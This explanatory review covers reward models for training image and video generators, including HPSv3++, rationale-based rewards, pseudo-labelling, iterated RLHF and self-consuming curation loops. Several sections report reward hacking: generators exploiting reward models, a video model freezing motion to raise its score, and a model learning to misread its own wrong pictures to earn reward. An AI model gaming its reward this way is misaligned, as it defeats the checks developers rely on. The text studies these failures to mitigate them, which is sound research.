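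Suppose the picture with two cups scores 1.2 and the one with three scores 0.4. Multiplying both scores by 1.4 raises the predicted chance that people prefer the first picture from 0.69 to 0.75, but the order stays the same, so accuracy can't improve. If the order had been wrong, the multiplication would only have raised the probability given to the wrong picture. Scaling all the scores this way wouldn't affect GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

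The researchers' own test supports this. When they trained the first-stage model only to spread out its scores, its accuracy on HPDv3 stayed at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps. The spread does have some effect, since pushing the scores together lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

In another test, the finished model received the same images while only the number for training progress changed. As this number rose from 0 to 1, the standard deviation for Qwen-Image pictures rose from 0.99 to 1.21. The pictures hadn't changed, so the wider spread contained no new information about them. Training had aimed to make the spread grow with this number, so the result shows that the method worked as designed, but not that the model judged late-stage images better.

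The rise in accuracy from 76.5% to 86.7% on HPDv3 is better evidence of improved judgement, but it must have another cause. Part of it may come from learning to rank generators, because HPDv3 pairs often contain images from generators of very different quality, and a model that recognises the better generator can get many of these pairs right. Accuracy also depended on how the network that estimates a generator's capability was trained. It reached 86.7% when this network started from random weights and learned along with the rest of the model, but only 77.8% when the researchers trained the network in advance and then froze it.

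The model's gains on the new labels can't come from recognising which generator made a picture, because Qwen-Image made both pictures in each pair. Its accuracy at judging how well pictures follow the prompt rose by more than 8 points in the second stage, even though the only human labels in that stage were aesthetic ones. The model may have learned something general about well-made images. Or the filter may have left mostly pairs in which the picture that followed the prompt better was also the more attractive one, since HPSv3's scores could rule out the others. The researchers didn't test the ranking loss separately, so its contribution is unclear.

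HPSv3++ also didn't outperform HPSv3 on every test. It was 5.5 points more accurate on GenAI-Bench but slightly less accurate on the older test sets from ImageRewardDB and Pick-a-Pic.

### Does HPSv3++ train a better generator?

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen-Image with HPSv3 as the reward and another with HPSv3++, using the same Flow-GRPO settings. Twelve annotators then compared the two copies' images for 100 prompts and chose the image that matched the prompt better and had better overall quality. They preferred images from the copy trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time.

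This is strong evidence that HPSv3++ was the better reward in that experiment. However, Qwen-Image also made all the images in the new dataset, and the annotators didn't judge images from any other generator. They didn't compare either copy with the original Qwen-Image, so the study doesn't show how much the training helped. The researchers also chose fairly aggressive training settings that made both reward models easier to exploit. With gentler settings, they found the difference between the images harder to see.

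Automatic tests of all three generators gave more mixed results. The table shows GenEval accuracy before training, at its measured peak during training, and after 500 steps.

| Generator and reward | Before (%) | Highest (%) | After 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3++ | 94.7 | 97.6 | 96.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3 | 87.0 | 89.3 | 82.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3++ | 87.0 | 90.8 | 90.3 |
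| SDXL, HPSv3 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| SDXL, HPSv3++ | 86.9 | 87.3 | 83.1 |

HPSv3++ clearly helped FLUX.1-dev, which kept its gains. SDXL still ended up worse than it started, but it declined less than with HPSv3. CLIP scores, which measure how well images match their prompts, fell further with HPSv3++ than with HPSv3 for both Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev. The researchers acknowledge that generators can still exploit HPSv3++, for example by producing images with subtle structural faults or highly repetitive patterns.

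### Reasons written after the choice

The labels in HPDv3++ record two separate qualities, but most preference data contains only an overall choice. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a model to fill in the missing reasons for the choices in about 80,000 existing pairs, 50,000 from text-to-image generation and 30,000 from image editing.

A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, first receives the prompt, the two images and the person's choice. It writes a rationale that rates each image from 1 to 4 on criteria such as prompt following and visual quality, and explains the ratings. Including the choice helps because without it, even strong VLMs' judgements often differ from people's.

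The same VLM then receives the rationale without the choice and must infer which image the person preferred. About 72% of the rationales pass this check. The others tend to be vague, support the wrong image or describe something that isn't there. Finally, a smaller VLM with 8 billion parameters learns to write the rationales that passed and predict the choice from the prompt and images alone. It also learns to rate a single image, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each one.

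The method has a mathematical justification. Let $x$ be the prompt and images, $y$ the person's choice, and $z$ a rationale. The smaller VLM should give the person's choice a high probability, $P(y|x)$, but calculating this directly would require adding up the contributions of every possible rationale. Wang, Wei and colleagues instead work with a lower bound:

$$\log P(y|x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(y|x,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,P(z|x)\big)$$

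Here $q$ stands for the rationales that the large VLM writes when it knows the choice. The first term is high when these rationales make the choice easy to predict, which the check tests. The second term penalizes the difference between these rationales and the ones the smaller VLM writes without knowing the choice. Training the smaller VLM on the rationales that pass the check reduces this penalty.

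However, a rationale can predict a choice without being true. The prompt for the check includes the rationale but not the images. Suppose an annotator chose the watercolour with three cups because it was beautiful. To justify this choice, the large VLM might write that the picture shows exactly two cups, as requested. This rationale predicts the choice, so it passes the check. The smaller VLM then learns to describe three cups as two, a mistake that the original label didn't contain.

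### How much do the rationales help?

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared their method with plain distillation, in which the smaller VLM learned from the same amount of the large VLM's output, which the large VLM generated without access to people's choices. They tested both methods on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) and on GenAI-Bench.

| Accuracy (%) | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench |
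|---|---|---|
| Smaller VLM before training | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| After plain distillation | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| After learning the checked rationales | 64.2 | 69.8 |
| Large VLM that wrote the rationales | 64.1 | 66.9 |

The smaller VLM ended up about as accurate as the large one on MMRB2 and more accurate on GenAI-Bench. But the comparison with distillation doesn't show how much of this comes from the written rationales, because they also gave the smaller VLM access to people's choices, which the distilled version didn't have. Training the same small VLM on the choices alone would separate the two effects.

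The new reward model also worked well in reinforcement learning. Wang, Wei and colleagues used it with DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.1-dev, and the model's score on UniGenBench++, a test covering many kinds of prompt, rose from 61.0 to 70.3. With the large VLM as the reward, the score reached only 66.5. They found that an ordinary VLM may give noticeably different scores to images of similar quality, and that training on preferences made the scores more stable. However, when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its score for drawing text fell from 15.2 to 10.1.

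A rationale can also improve an image without further training of the generator. If the reward model gives the image any rating below 3, it rewrites the user's prompt to address the fault, and the generator produces a new image. This raised one image-editing model's score on an editing test from 3.52 to 4.01, compared with 3.84 from reinforcement learning.

Wang, Wei and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder when the reward model has to justify its score. This is plausible when the justification depends on what is in the picture, and their example images stayed good for longer. But the justification helps only if the reward model bases its choice on the reasons it writes.

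### A second model that checks the reasons

Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, found that a model's answer doesn't always follow from its written reasoning. They used GRPO to train a VLM to write out its reasoning and then predict which of two images people had preferred. On a set of images from newer generators, a language model judged that 10.1% of the VLM's answers contradicted the reasoning it had written. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking", accuracy was 73%, compared with 72% before.

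They then added a second VLM, called the listener, which doesn't change during training. The listener sees the images, the prompt and the reasoning without the final answer, and gives a probability $p$ that people preferred the image they actually chose. The reward for the VLM in training is:

$$r=r_{\text{format}}+0.5\,r_{\text{correct}}+0.5\,\max(0,\,p-0.5)$$

The first two terms are 1 or 0, depending on whether the output has the right format and whether the answer matches people's choice. If both are right, the reward is 1.7 when the listener gives a probability of 0.9 and 1.5 when it gives 0.4. Reasoning that leads the listener to the right image raises the reward a little, but a correct answer still adds at least twice as much as the most the listener can add.

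Accuracy on ImageRewardDB's test pairs barely rose, from 67.2% to 67.4%. On the newer images, where the test included only pairs on which people largely agreed, it rose from 72% to 76%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points for each figure. Contradictions fell from 10.1% to 8.3%. Replacing the reasoning with the fixed sentence now reduced accuracy from 76% to 70%, which is good evidence that the answers had come to depend on the reasoning.

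The method still uses human choices as the right answers. The listener makes the reasoning more useful for predicting those choices, but not necessarily more accurate about the image. It is an ordinary VLM and may also miss the third cup. If people chose that picture, reasoning that wrongly praises it for showing two cups can still earn the bonus.

### A model that labels its own training data

Pseudo-labels remove the need for a person to judge each new pair. The most detailed recent experiments use text-only reward models, so the results may not carry over to images. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) started with 40,500 pairs of written answers, along with people's preferences and explanations. They used these to train a separate model to explain a given preference, then had it write rationales for about 1 million pairs that already had labels. In at least one source of those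 pairs, the labels came from a language model rather than people.

The explaining model writes four rationales for each pair, and the researchers keep the most specific one. They judge this by how much more likely each rationale is given the pair and the preference than on its own. A general remark such as "this answer is clearer" scores low because it could fit almost any pair.

A reward model first learns from these million pairs and then goes through three rounds of self-training. In each round, it labels new pairs, the explaining model writes rationales for those labels, and the reward model learns from the results. To reduce wrong labels, the researchers take the majority answer from several predictions, discard badly formed outputs, and keep only the 500,000 labels with the highest confidence out of 750,000 examples. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 gave worse results. After the last round,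 the reward model trains once more on the human explanations.

On RM-Bench, a test with pairs of written answers, GRAM-R² was right 85.7% of the time. A reward model trained on the same million labels, without rationales or self-training, reached 79.2%. GRAM-R² reached 80.4% without rationales, and 84.1% when it wrote its own rationales for the unlabelled data. Having a separate model write the rationales helped, but less than including rationales at all.

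Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use a different guard. Their reward model, which also judges only text, compares the same two answers eight times. Each vote counts as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second, and the researchers add the average of these votes to the average of the model's earlier labels for that pair. The sign of the total becomes the new label:

$$\hat y=\mathrm{sign}\left(\bar y_{\text{now}}+\bar y_{\text{past}}\right)$$

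Suppose five of the eight current votes favour the first answer, for an average of −0.25. If two of three earlier labels favoured the second, their average is 0.33. The total is 0.08, so the second answer wins despite losing the current vote. If the total is zero, the pair has no effect on training. The model also receives a small bonus when its label matches the pseudo-label and its explanation resembles the others it wrote for the same pair.

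During training, the pseudo-labels' agreement with the human labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five tests rose from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on human labels. The improvement depended on the earlier labels, without which average accuracy was only 70.4%.

Surprisingly, pseudo-labels did slightly better than human ones. But human labels still helped to choose the training pairs, even though Liang, Liu and colleagues describe the method as working without human annotations. They removed every pair on which the untrained model matched the human label in all eight attempts, to concentrate training on harder cases. Someone with no human labels couldn't make this selection in the same way.

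Both methods are better at removing unstable labels than consistent mistakes. Repeated voting may correct the errors of a reward model that only sometimes prefers the wrong answer. But a model that always prefers the longer answer will give the same label each time, with high confidence and similar explanations, so neither method will remove its mistaken labels.

Some researchers have used related methods for images. *MSRL* (2026) first trains a reward model on preferences between written answers, then adapts it to images, starting with captions in place of pictures. This raised accuracy from 66.6% to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 70.2% to 75.7% on GenAI-Bench, without any new preference labels for images. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) has a model create preference pairs of answers about images, and also reuses people's choices between generated pictures. It turns each choice into a written verdict,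 like UnifiedReward's, that a reward model can learn to prefer over the opposite verdict.

### Helping people to judge

In the methods so far, models do some of the labelling or check it afterwards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) instead proposes using models to help people make the judgements, which it calls recursive reward modelling. The paper is mainly concerned with tasks that people can't evaluate on their own.

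People first use ordinary reward modelling to train a system, $A_1$. $A_1$ then helps them evaluate a second system, $A_2$, which does a harder task. In general, $A_{k-1}$ helps people train $A_k$.

Suppose a user wants a 200-page illustrated assembly manual. Nobody could easily check every drawing against the parts list. But people can judge whether a system has counted the screws in a single drawing correctly, so they can train a system to count them. Other systems could learn to check the labels or find steps that are out of order. A person would then use these systems' reports to decide which of two manuals is better, and those decisions would train the reward model for the system that writes manuals.

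The proposal assumes that evaluating an output is easier than producing it, and that each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps people to judge. Counting screws in a drawing is clearly easier than writing the manual. But some important qualities may not divide into such narrow tasks, since each page could pass its own checks while the manual as a whole remained confusing.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes two further problems. People's feedback may not be enough to keep the reward model accurate on the outputs the system produces. People also need a way to detect deceptive or dangerous behaviour in the system and the reward model. One possible remedy is for people to keep correcting the reward model during training.

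Unlike the filter for HPDv3++, this approach leaves the final decision to a person, who can look at a picture and disagree with a report that it contains two cups. But helpers are most useful when people can't check everything themselves, and a person who trusts a mistaken report without looking will repeat the mistake. The resulting label will look like any other human judgement, and the next reward model will learn from it in the same way.

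## What goes wrong over repeated rounds?

Each round of training moves the generator towards pictures that the reward model scores highly, which may be of a kind nobody has labelled, like the garish pictures described earlier. New labels can correct the scores for these pictures, but the next round moves the generator again, possibly towards another unlabelled kind.

Developers can freeze the reward model and stop training the generator before the scores become too unreliable. They can also retrain the reward model on new labels between rounds, or keep refitting it while the generator trains.

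### Why more of the same labels don't help

Collecting more labels on the original generator's outputs doesn't solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show this for language models. A reward model usually can't represent people's preferences exactly, so training makes it most accurate on the outputs in its data. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the weights that best fit people's choices between the original generator's outputs, and $\theta^*$ the weights that best fit their choices between the current generator's outputs. If $L_{\text{now}}$ is the loss on current outputs, then by definition:

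$$L_{\text{now}}(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ L_{\text{now}}(\theta^*)$$

More labels on old outputs bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, so the gap can remain even with unlimited data. Suppose people like stronger colours up to a point, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best line slopes up for dull pictures and down for garish ones. More labels on dull pictures estimate the upward slope more precisely, but the model still gives higher scores to stronger colours when the pictures are already garish.

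Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels but give more weight to pairs that the current generator would be likely to produce:

$$w=\frac{p_{\text{now}}(x_w|c)\;p_{\text{now}}(x_l|c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_w|c)\;p_{\text{old}}(x_l|c)}$$

If the current generator is three times as likely as the old one to produce the preferred output and twice as likely to produce the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of six. The researchers retrain the reward model with these weights after every block of generator updates. On a summarising task and a chatbot task, this method gave better results than standard reinforcement learning and DPO, without any new labels.

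Reweighting can't supply examples that the data lacks. If the original generator almost never made a garish picture, the dataset may contain none, or only one, which would get an enormous weight. The researchers' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The method also needs the probability of a whole output, which is easy to compute for text generators but hard for most image generators.

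### Retraining on new labels between rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested which problems new labels can fix. They ran four rounds with a small language model as the generator. In each round, the latest generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and used it to train the generator for 6,000 steps.

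In the first round, the simulated annotator's ratings collapsed to below zero as the generator moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, with retrained reward models and a generator that restarted from the original each time, the ratings stayed positive at the same distance. The small reward model's scores had also come much closer to the annotator's.

Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. Training on only the newest labels worked less well, as did training on a fixed number of labels drawn from all the rounds. Averaging the old and new reward models was no better than using the newest one alone, although averaging their scores worked better when the reward models were larger.

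The generator's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's generator, it exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average rating never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers blame a loss of variety in its answers, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to compare. Starting partway between the old and new generators gave steady improvement on average, but didn't fix the worst runs.

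New labels repaired the reward model but not a generator that had already learned unwanted behaviours. Restarting the generator removes those behaviours but also discards anything useful it had learned.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The task was also easier than it would be with human annotators, because the simulated annotator applied the same standard to every answer in every round. Human annotators may overlook the number of cups in every round, and retraining on their labels would repeat the omission.

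### A video generator that stops moving

Collecting labels between rounds is too slow if the generator needs only a few hundred updates to start producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, found that this happens with the video generator Wan2.1. Their reward model is a small network attached to the generator's layers. It scores partly denoised latents, and its gradient passes back into the generator, much as in ReFL. With no other restraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100.

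Continuing to train the generator on real videos at the same time slowed the decline. The table shows a run of this kind with a frozen reward model. The motion measure is the percentage of videos with clear movement, and subject consistency measures how little the subject changes between frames.

| Generator updates | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Motion | 68.1 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
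| Imaging quality | 67.9 | 67.1 | 64.2 |
| Subject consistency | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |

The reward rose while most videos turned into nearly still pictures. Subject consistency improved only because a subject that doesn't move looks the same in every frame. Elsewhere the paper gives different figures for 500 updates, with motion almost unchanged at 67.1 and imaging quality already down to 60.0, so it's unclear whether motion or imaging quality fell first.

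The reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones even before training, at 0.67 against 0.55. After 1,000 updates, the gap had widened, with scores of 0.78 and 0.54. Generated videos had also become less varied in the features that the reward model uses. In a larger sample from a frozen run, real and generated videos formed almost completely separate groups, and the generated ones received uniformly high scores.

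### Why constant refitting also failed

As a remedy, Su, Han and colleagues kept refitting the reward model on the generator's newest videos. The motion score first improved to 89.7, but then fell to 19.4 in the same run and to 16.7 in a run with a higher learning rate.

The problem came partly from training the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9 for every video. The refitted reward model could barely distinguish real videos from generated ones and gave both about 0.55. The generator therefore never reached the target, and every update pushed for higher scores even when its videos already scored as well as real ones.

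Their method, CoRe, refits the reward model ten times for every generator update. It uses three videos for the same prompt: the generator's newest video $\hat{x}$, a preferred video $x^+$ and a less preferred one $x^-$. The last two come from an existing preference dataset, and the researchers treat them as real videos. If $\ell$ is the reward model's score, the loss is:

$$L_R=\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat{x})-\ell(x^+)}\big)+0.5\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

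Each term is a Bradley–Terry loss. The first trains the reward model to score the preferred video above the generated one. With this term alone, the model could learn to recognise generated videos by some harmless trace that viewers would never notice. The second term compares two real videos, where that trace doesn't help, so the model has to learn something about quality.

No person judges the new videos. The first term always treats the preferred real video as better, so the loss pushes the generated video's score down even when the generated video is better.

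CoRe restrains the generator in three ways:

- The target is now relative. The generator only has to match the score of the preferred video for the same prompt, and the reward stops pushing once it does. This happened in 44% of updates.
- A second term, the kernel anchor, pulls the generated video's features towards those of that preferred video.
- The generator keeps training on real videos in the ordinary way.

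| | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Refitting without these restraints, at its peak | 89.7 | 63.8 | 95.6 |
| The same run, 450 updates later | 19.4 | 62.1 | 97.5 |
| CoRe | 86.7 | 64.4 | 92.9 |

CoRe kept the videos moving, but imaging quality fell by 3.5 points, to about the same level as in the frozen run after 1,000 updates. An appendix lists lower results for what appear to be the same CoRe runs, with motion at 82 to 85 and imaging quality at about 61, so the drop in imaging quality may be nearly twice as large. No people rated the videos.

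According to the paper, CoRe differs from the unrestrained runs only in how it trains the generator. If so, the three-way loss alone didn't prevent the collapse. In a separate comparison, motion stayed close to the original with the relative target, at 69.4, but fell to 56.9 with the fixed target. The kernel anchor added a further 12 to 15 points. Su, Han and colleagues found that the anchor makes the generator copy the camera and object movement of the real video, so much of the gain in motion comes from imitation rather than from the score.

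The test was also short. By the paper's description, CoRe's generator had received only about 200 updates, while the unrestrained run at the same learning rate took about 550 to reach 19.4. The anchors helped at the same stage of training, but a longer run would be needed to tell whether they prevent a collapse or only delay it.

### A judge that learns to recognise good pictures

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, apply a similar idea to still images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO while updating the reward model to tell the generator's pictures from reference pictures. A stronger generator, Qwen-Image, made eight reference pictures for each prompt. The reward model $R$ gives a number between 0 and 1 and learns from this loss:

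$$L=-\log R(x_{\text{ref}})-\log\big(1-R(x_{\text{gen}})\big)$$

In one version, $R$ starts as PickScore. The researchers update it only when the generator's pictures score higher on average than the reference pictures, which they take as a sign of reward hacking. The trained generator reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO. But twelve expert evaluators who compared the results on 100 prompts preferred the new method's image quality 70% of the time.

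This is good evidence that the updates reduced hacking, because the two generators had nearly equal scores and differed mainly in quality. But the updates didn't remove PickScore's bias. Compared with pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 before training, the new ones won on aesthetics but still had worse image quality.

The second version replaces PickScore with DINO, a vision model that learned general visual features without preference labels. DINO stays fixed, and a small network on top learns to tell reference pictures from generated ones. On aesthetics, the evaluators preferred the resulting pictures to the original generator's 72.4% of the time. They also rated them higher for quality and matching the prompt. GenEval accuracy rose from 61% to 69%.

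### "Looks real" and "is what was asked for"

The loss in Adv-GRPO doesn't contain the prompt. If training finds the best possible judge for this loss, its score for a picture $x$ is:

$$R(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

A picture three times as common among the reference pictures as among the generated ones scores 0.75, whatever its prompt. The DINO judge therefore gives a convincing watercolour of three cups the same score whether the user asked for two cups or three. PickScore still compares each picture with its prompt, but it is now trained to recognise reference pictures rather than to check whether a picture matches the request.

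The higher GenEval accuracy shows that such a judge can still help a generator follow prompts. Perhaps the generator previously drew some objects so badly that the detector missed them, and drawing them more clearly fixed that. This wouldn't help the judge choose between two equally clear pictures with different numbers of cups.

Qwen-Image's mistakes can pass into the reward too. If it often draws three cups when the prompt asks for two, those pictures still count as good examples. A judge could learn to check whether a picture follows its prompt if its training included attractive pictures that don't. The CrossPairs described earlier do this by pairing a picture with a wrong caption. CoRe's third video does something similar for quality, because it is a real video but a worse one.

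### Why people's choices reduce variety

Repeated rounds can also cause problems without a reward model. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge from the four made for each prompt. A generator trained on such data learns from the pictures that users preferred from earlier generators.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens over repeated rounds. In its main model, the generator makes $K$ pictures and a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the picture's reward. With two pictures, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next generator learns only from the chosen pictures and reproduces their distribution exactly. The reward function stays the same in every round and has an upper limit.

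Suppose half of a generator's pictures are dull watercolours of two cups and half are lovely watercolours of three, and users choose the lovely one 70% of the time when they see one of each. If $p$ is the share of lovely pictures and users choose between two at a time, the share in the next round is:

$$p'=p^2+2p(1-p)\times0.7$$

The first term covers pairs in which both pictures are lovely, and the second covers pairs with one of each. The share of lovely pictures rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 90% after five and 99% after ten. The users' mild preference hasn't changed, but pictures with the correct number of cups have almost disappeared.

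Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $t$ is the round and $r_*$ is the highest reward the first generator can reach. The average of $e^r$ keeps rising as long as some pictures have higher rewards than others. Because $r_*$ limits this average, the variance must shrink to zero. In the end, only pictures with the highest reward remain.

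If many different pictures share the highest reward, they can all survive in their original proportions. Everything with a lower reward disappears, including pictures that a minority of users would choose.

When users choose among very many pictures, each round multiplies a picture's probability by $e^r$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as maximising the reward once with a KL penalty of weight $\beta=1/t$, even though nobody set out to train on a reward. Ten rounds therefore correspond to a penalty weight of 0.1, and more rounds weaken the penalty further.

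This also leaves the next reward model with few comparisons that involve counting. In the example, half of all random pairs initially contain one picture with two cups and one with three, but fewer than 2% do after ten rounds.

### What real data changes

Ferbach and colleagues then mix the chosen pictures with real ones, or with pictures from the first generator. In the cups example, suppose two thirds of each round's training data has the original even split and one third comes from users' choices. The share of lovely three-cup pictures then settles at about 55%.

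The average reward still ends up above its starting value, but the generator can't drift without limit. If $s$ is the share of chosen pictures in the training data and $s$ is less than $1/K$, then in every round:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\ \le\ \log\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

With two pictures per choice and $s$ at one third, the limit is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With four pictures per choice, as on Midjourney, the guarantee holds only if chosen pictures make up less than a quarter of the data. With a larger share, this proof no longer rules out a large drift, though a collapse won't necessarily follow.

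The researchers also tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes displaced the other classes within ten rounds. When the reward was its confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the classes roughly equal while the reward still rose.

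Real generators don't reproduce their training data exactly, and users don't all share one reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies users with different preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines the effect of deliberately corrupting the choices. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, adding a limited amount of real data didn't protect the generator.

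### Generators that score themselves

Some models can both make pictures and answer questions about them, and they are often better at answering the questions. Researchers have therefore tried using such a model as its own reward model, without human labels for the new pictures.

*SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model called Bagel using its own scores. Bagel generates pictures, then gives each one a score $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for its overall layout and a score $R$ from −1 to 1 for each region containing an object. The part of the model that scores pictures stays frozen, while the generator learns to copy its own pictures, with each region weighted by $\alpha R+0.5$. A region with a weight of 1.4 has a strong influence, while a negative weight pushes the generator away from what it drew.

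On T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts with several objects and relations, Bagel's score rose from 82.2 to 86.6 after training. When Bagel wrote out its reasoning before drawing, the score rose from 84.5 to 88.4. The paper's headline figure, a rise from 82.2 to 88.4, overstates the effect of training because it compares the untrained model without reasoning to the trained model with reasoning.

A large VLM graded these results, and older automatic measures showed smaller gains. For complex prompts, scores rose by 5.4 points when graded by the VLM and by 1.3 on the older measure. Training with an outside 32-billion-parameter VLM as the judge worked almost as well, with a score of 88.0, so little of the gain depended on Bagel judging itself.

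*UniRL* (Mao, Yang and Shou, 2025) takes the correct answers for training from the prompts. If the prompt is "a photo of three vases", the model draws a picture and then answers a question about how many items it shows. The correct answer is "three vases", and training makes that answer more likely by changing both how the model draws and how it answers. The table gives results in per cent for two models. Show-o learned directly from the correct answers, and Janus learned through GRPO.

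| | Show-o before | Show-o after | Janus before | Janus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 60 | 77 | 60 | 65 |
| Drawing the right position | 25 | 55 | 49 | 62 |
| Drawing the right number | 67 | 62 | 29 | 27 |
| Counting objects in other models' pictures | 79 | 71 | 92 | 83 |

Both models got much better at placing objects, but neither got better at drawing the right number, and both got worse at counting.

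The answer key may explain this, because it is correct only when the picture matches the prompt. Before training, Janus drew the right number of objects for only 29% of GenEval's counting prompts. If it did about as well on the training prompts, around seven in ten of its counting pictures had the wrong answer in the key. When Janus drew four vases for a prompt that specified three, training rewarded it for answering "three", so a model can earn the reward by learning to misread the pictures it gets wrong.

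SRUM avoids this because its judge stays frozen, and Bagel's score for drawing the right number of objects rose from 70.4 to 78.5. But a frozen judge keeps its original weaknesses. SRUM's judge is instructed to score each object on whether it is relevant and well drawn, so a good picture of a third cup could score highly even if the prompt asked for two. The layout score would then have to penalise the mistake.

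Neither loop can detect an error that the model makes both when it draws and when it judges. In an example from Jin and colleagues, 1 stands for apple, 2 for banana and 3 for watermelon, and the prompt asks for the fruit that matches 1 + 3 − 2 + 1. The answer is watermelon, but Bagel gets the sum wrong and draws an apple. If it makes the same mistake when it checks the picture, it will give the apple a high score.

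Training the judge alongside the generator doesn't necessarily help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* suggests that when the two adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. In a loop like UniRL's, the model's drawings and its answers about them could increasingly agree while both were wrong about the number of vases.

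## How can one tell whether a new reward model is better?

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which people have labelled but the models haven't trained on. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the image people preferred. This test is easy to run because it doesn't require training a generator or collecting new labels. However, the more accurate reward model doesn't always lead to better images.

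### Why no model can reach 100%

Suppose again that 70% of people prefer the lovely watercolour of three cups to the duller one that correctly shows two. If the label records one person's choice, a reward model can match the label at most 70% of the time, by always picking the lovely picture. If the label is the majority vote of three people, the limit rises to 78%.

Agreement between annotators roughly indicates this limit. The twenty artists behind HPDv3's entry test agreed with one another about 80% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, about 89% of artists would prefer the more popular image in each pair (since 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80), and a perfect reward model would match one artist's choice 89% of the time. But the artists would also agree 80% of the time if they were unanimous on 60% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then no model could match one artist's choice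 more than 80% of the time.

Wrong labels lower the limit further. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found mismatched images and incorrect labels in GenAI-Bench, a widely used test. Three experts relabelled its pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.8%, and HPSv3's from 70.9% to 81.0%. Some of this rise must come from removing pairs on which careful people disagree, rather than from removing labelling mistakes. The cleaning also changed how some models ranked. A recent version of UnifiedReward was slightly ahead of the second Human Preference Score on the full test, at 69.2% against 68.8%, but well behind on the cleaned one, at 72.8% against 78.1%.

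### What the main benchmarks contain

The text-to-image part of GenAI-Bench has about 1,700 pairs, labelled by users of GenAI Arena, a website for comparing generators. A different test, made of complex prompts, is also called GenAI-Bench. MJ-Bench also covers generated images. Its pairs test faithfulness to the prompt, safety, image quality and social bias, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

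VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs of written answers about images, with 749 on hallucination, 317 on reasoning and 181 on general instructions. Overall accuracy therefore depends mostly on the hallucination pairs. Zhang and colleagues explain that researchers also report a macro average, which gives each category equal weight. One reward model in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* was right on 81.0% of the hallucination pairs, 66.3% of the reasoning pairs and 47.5% of the general ones. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, but its macro average was 64.9%.

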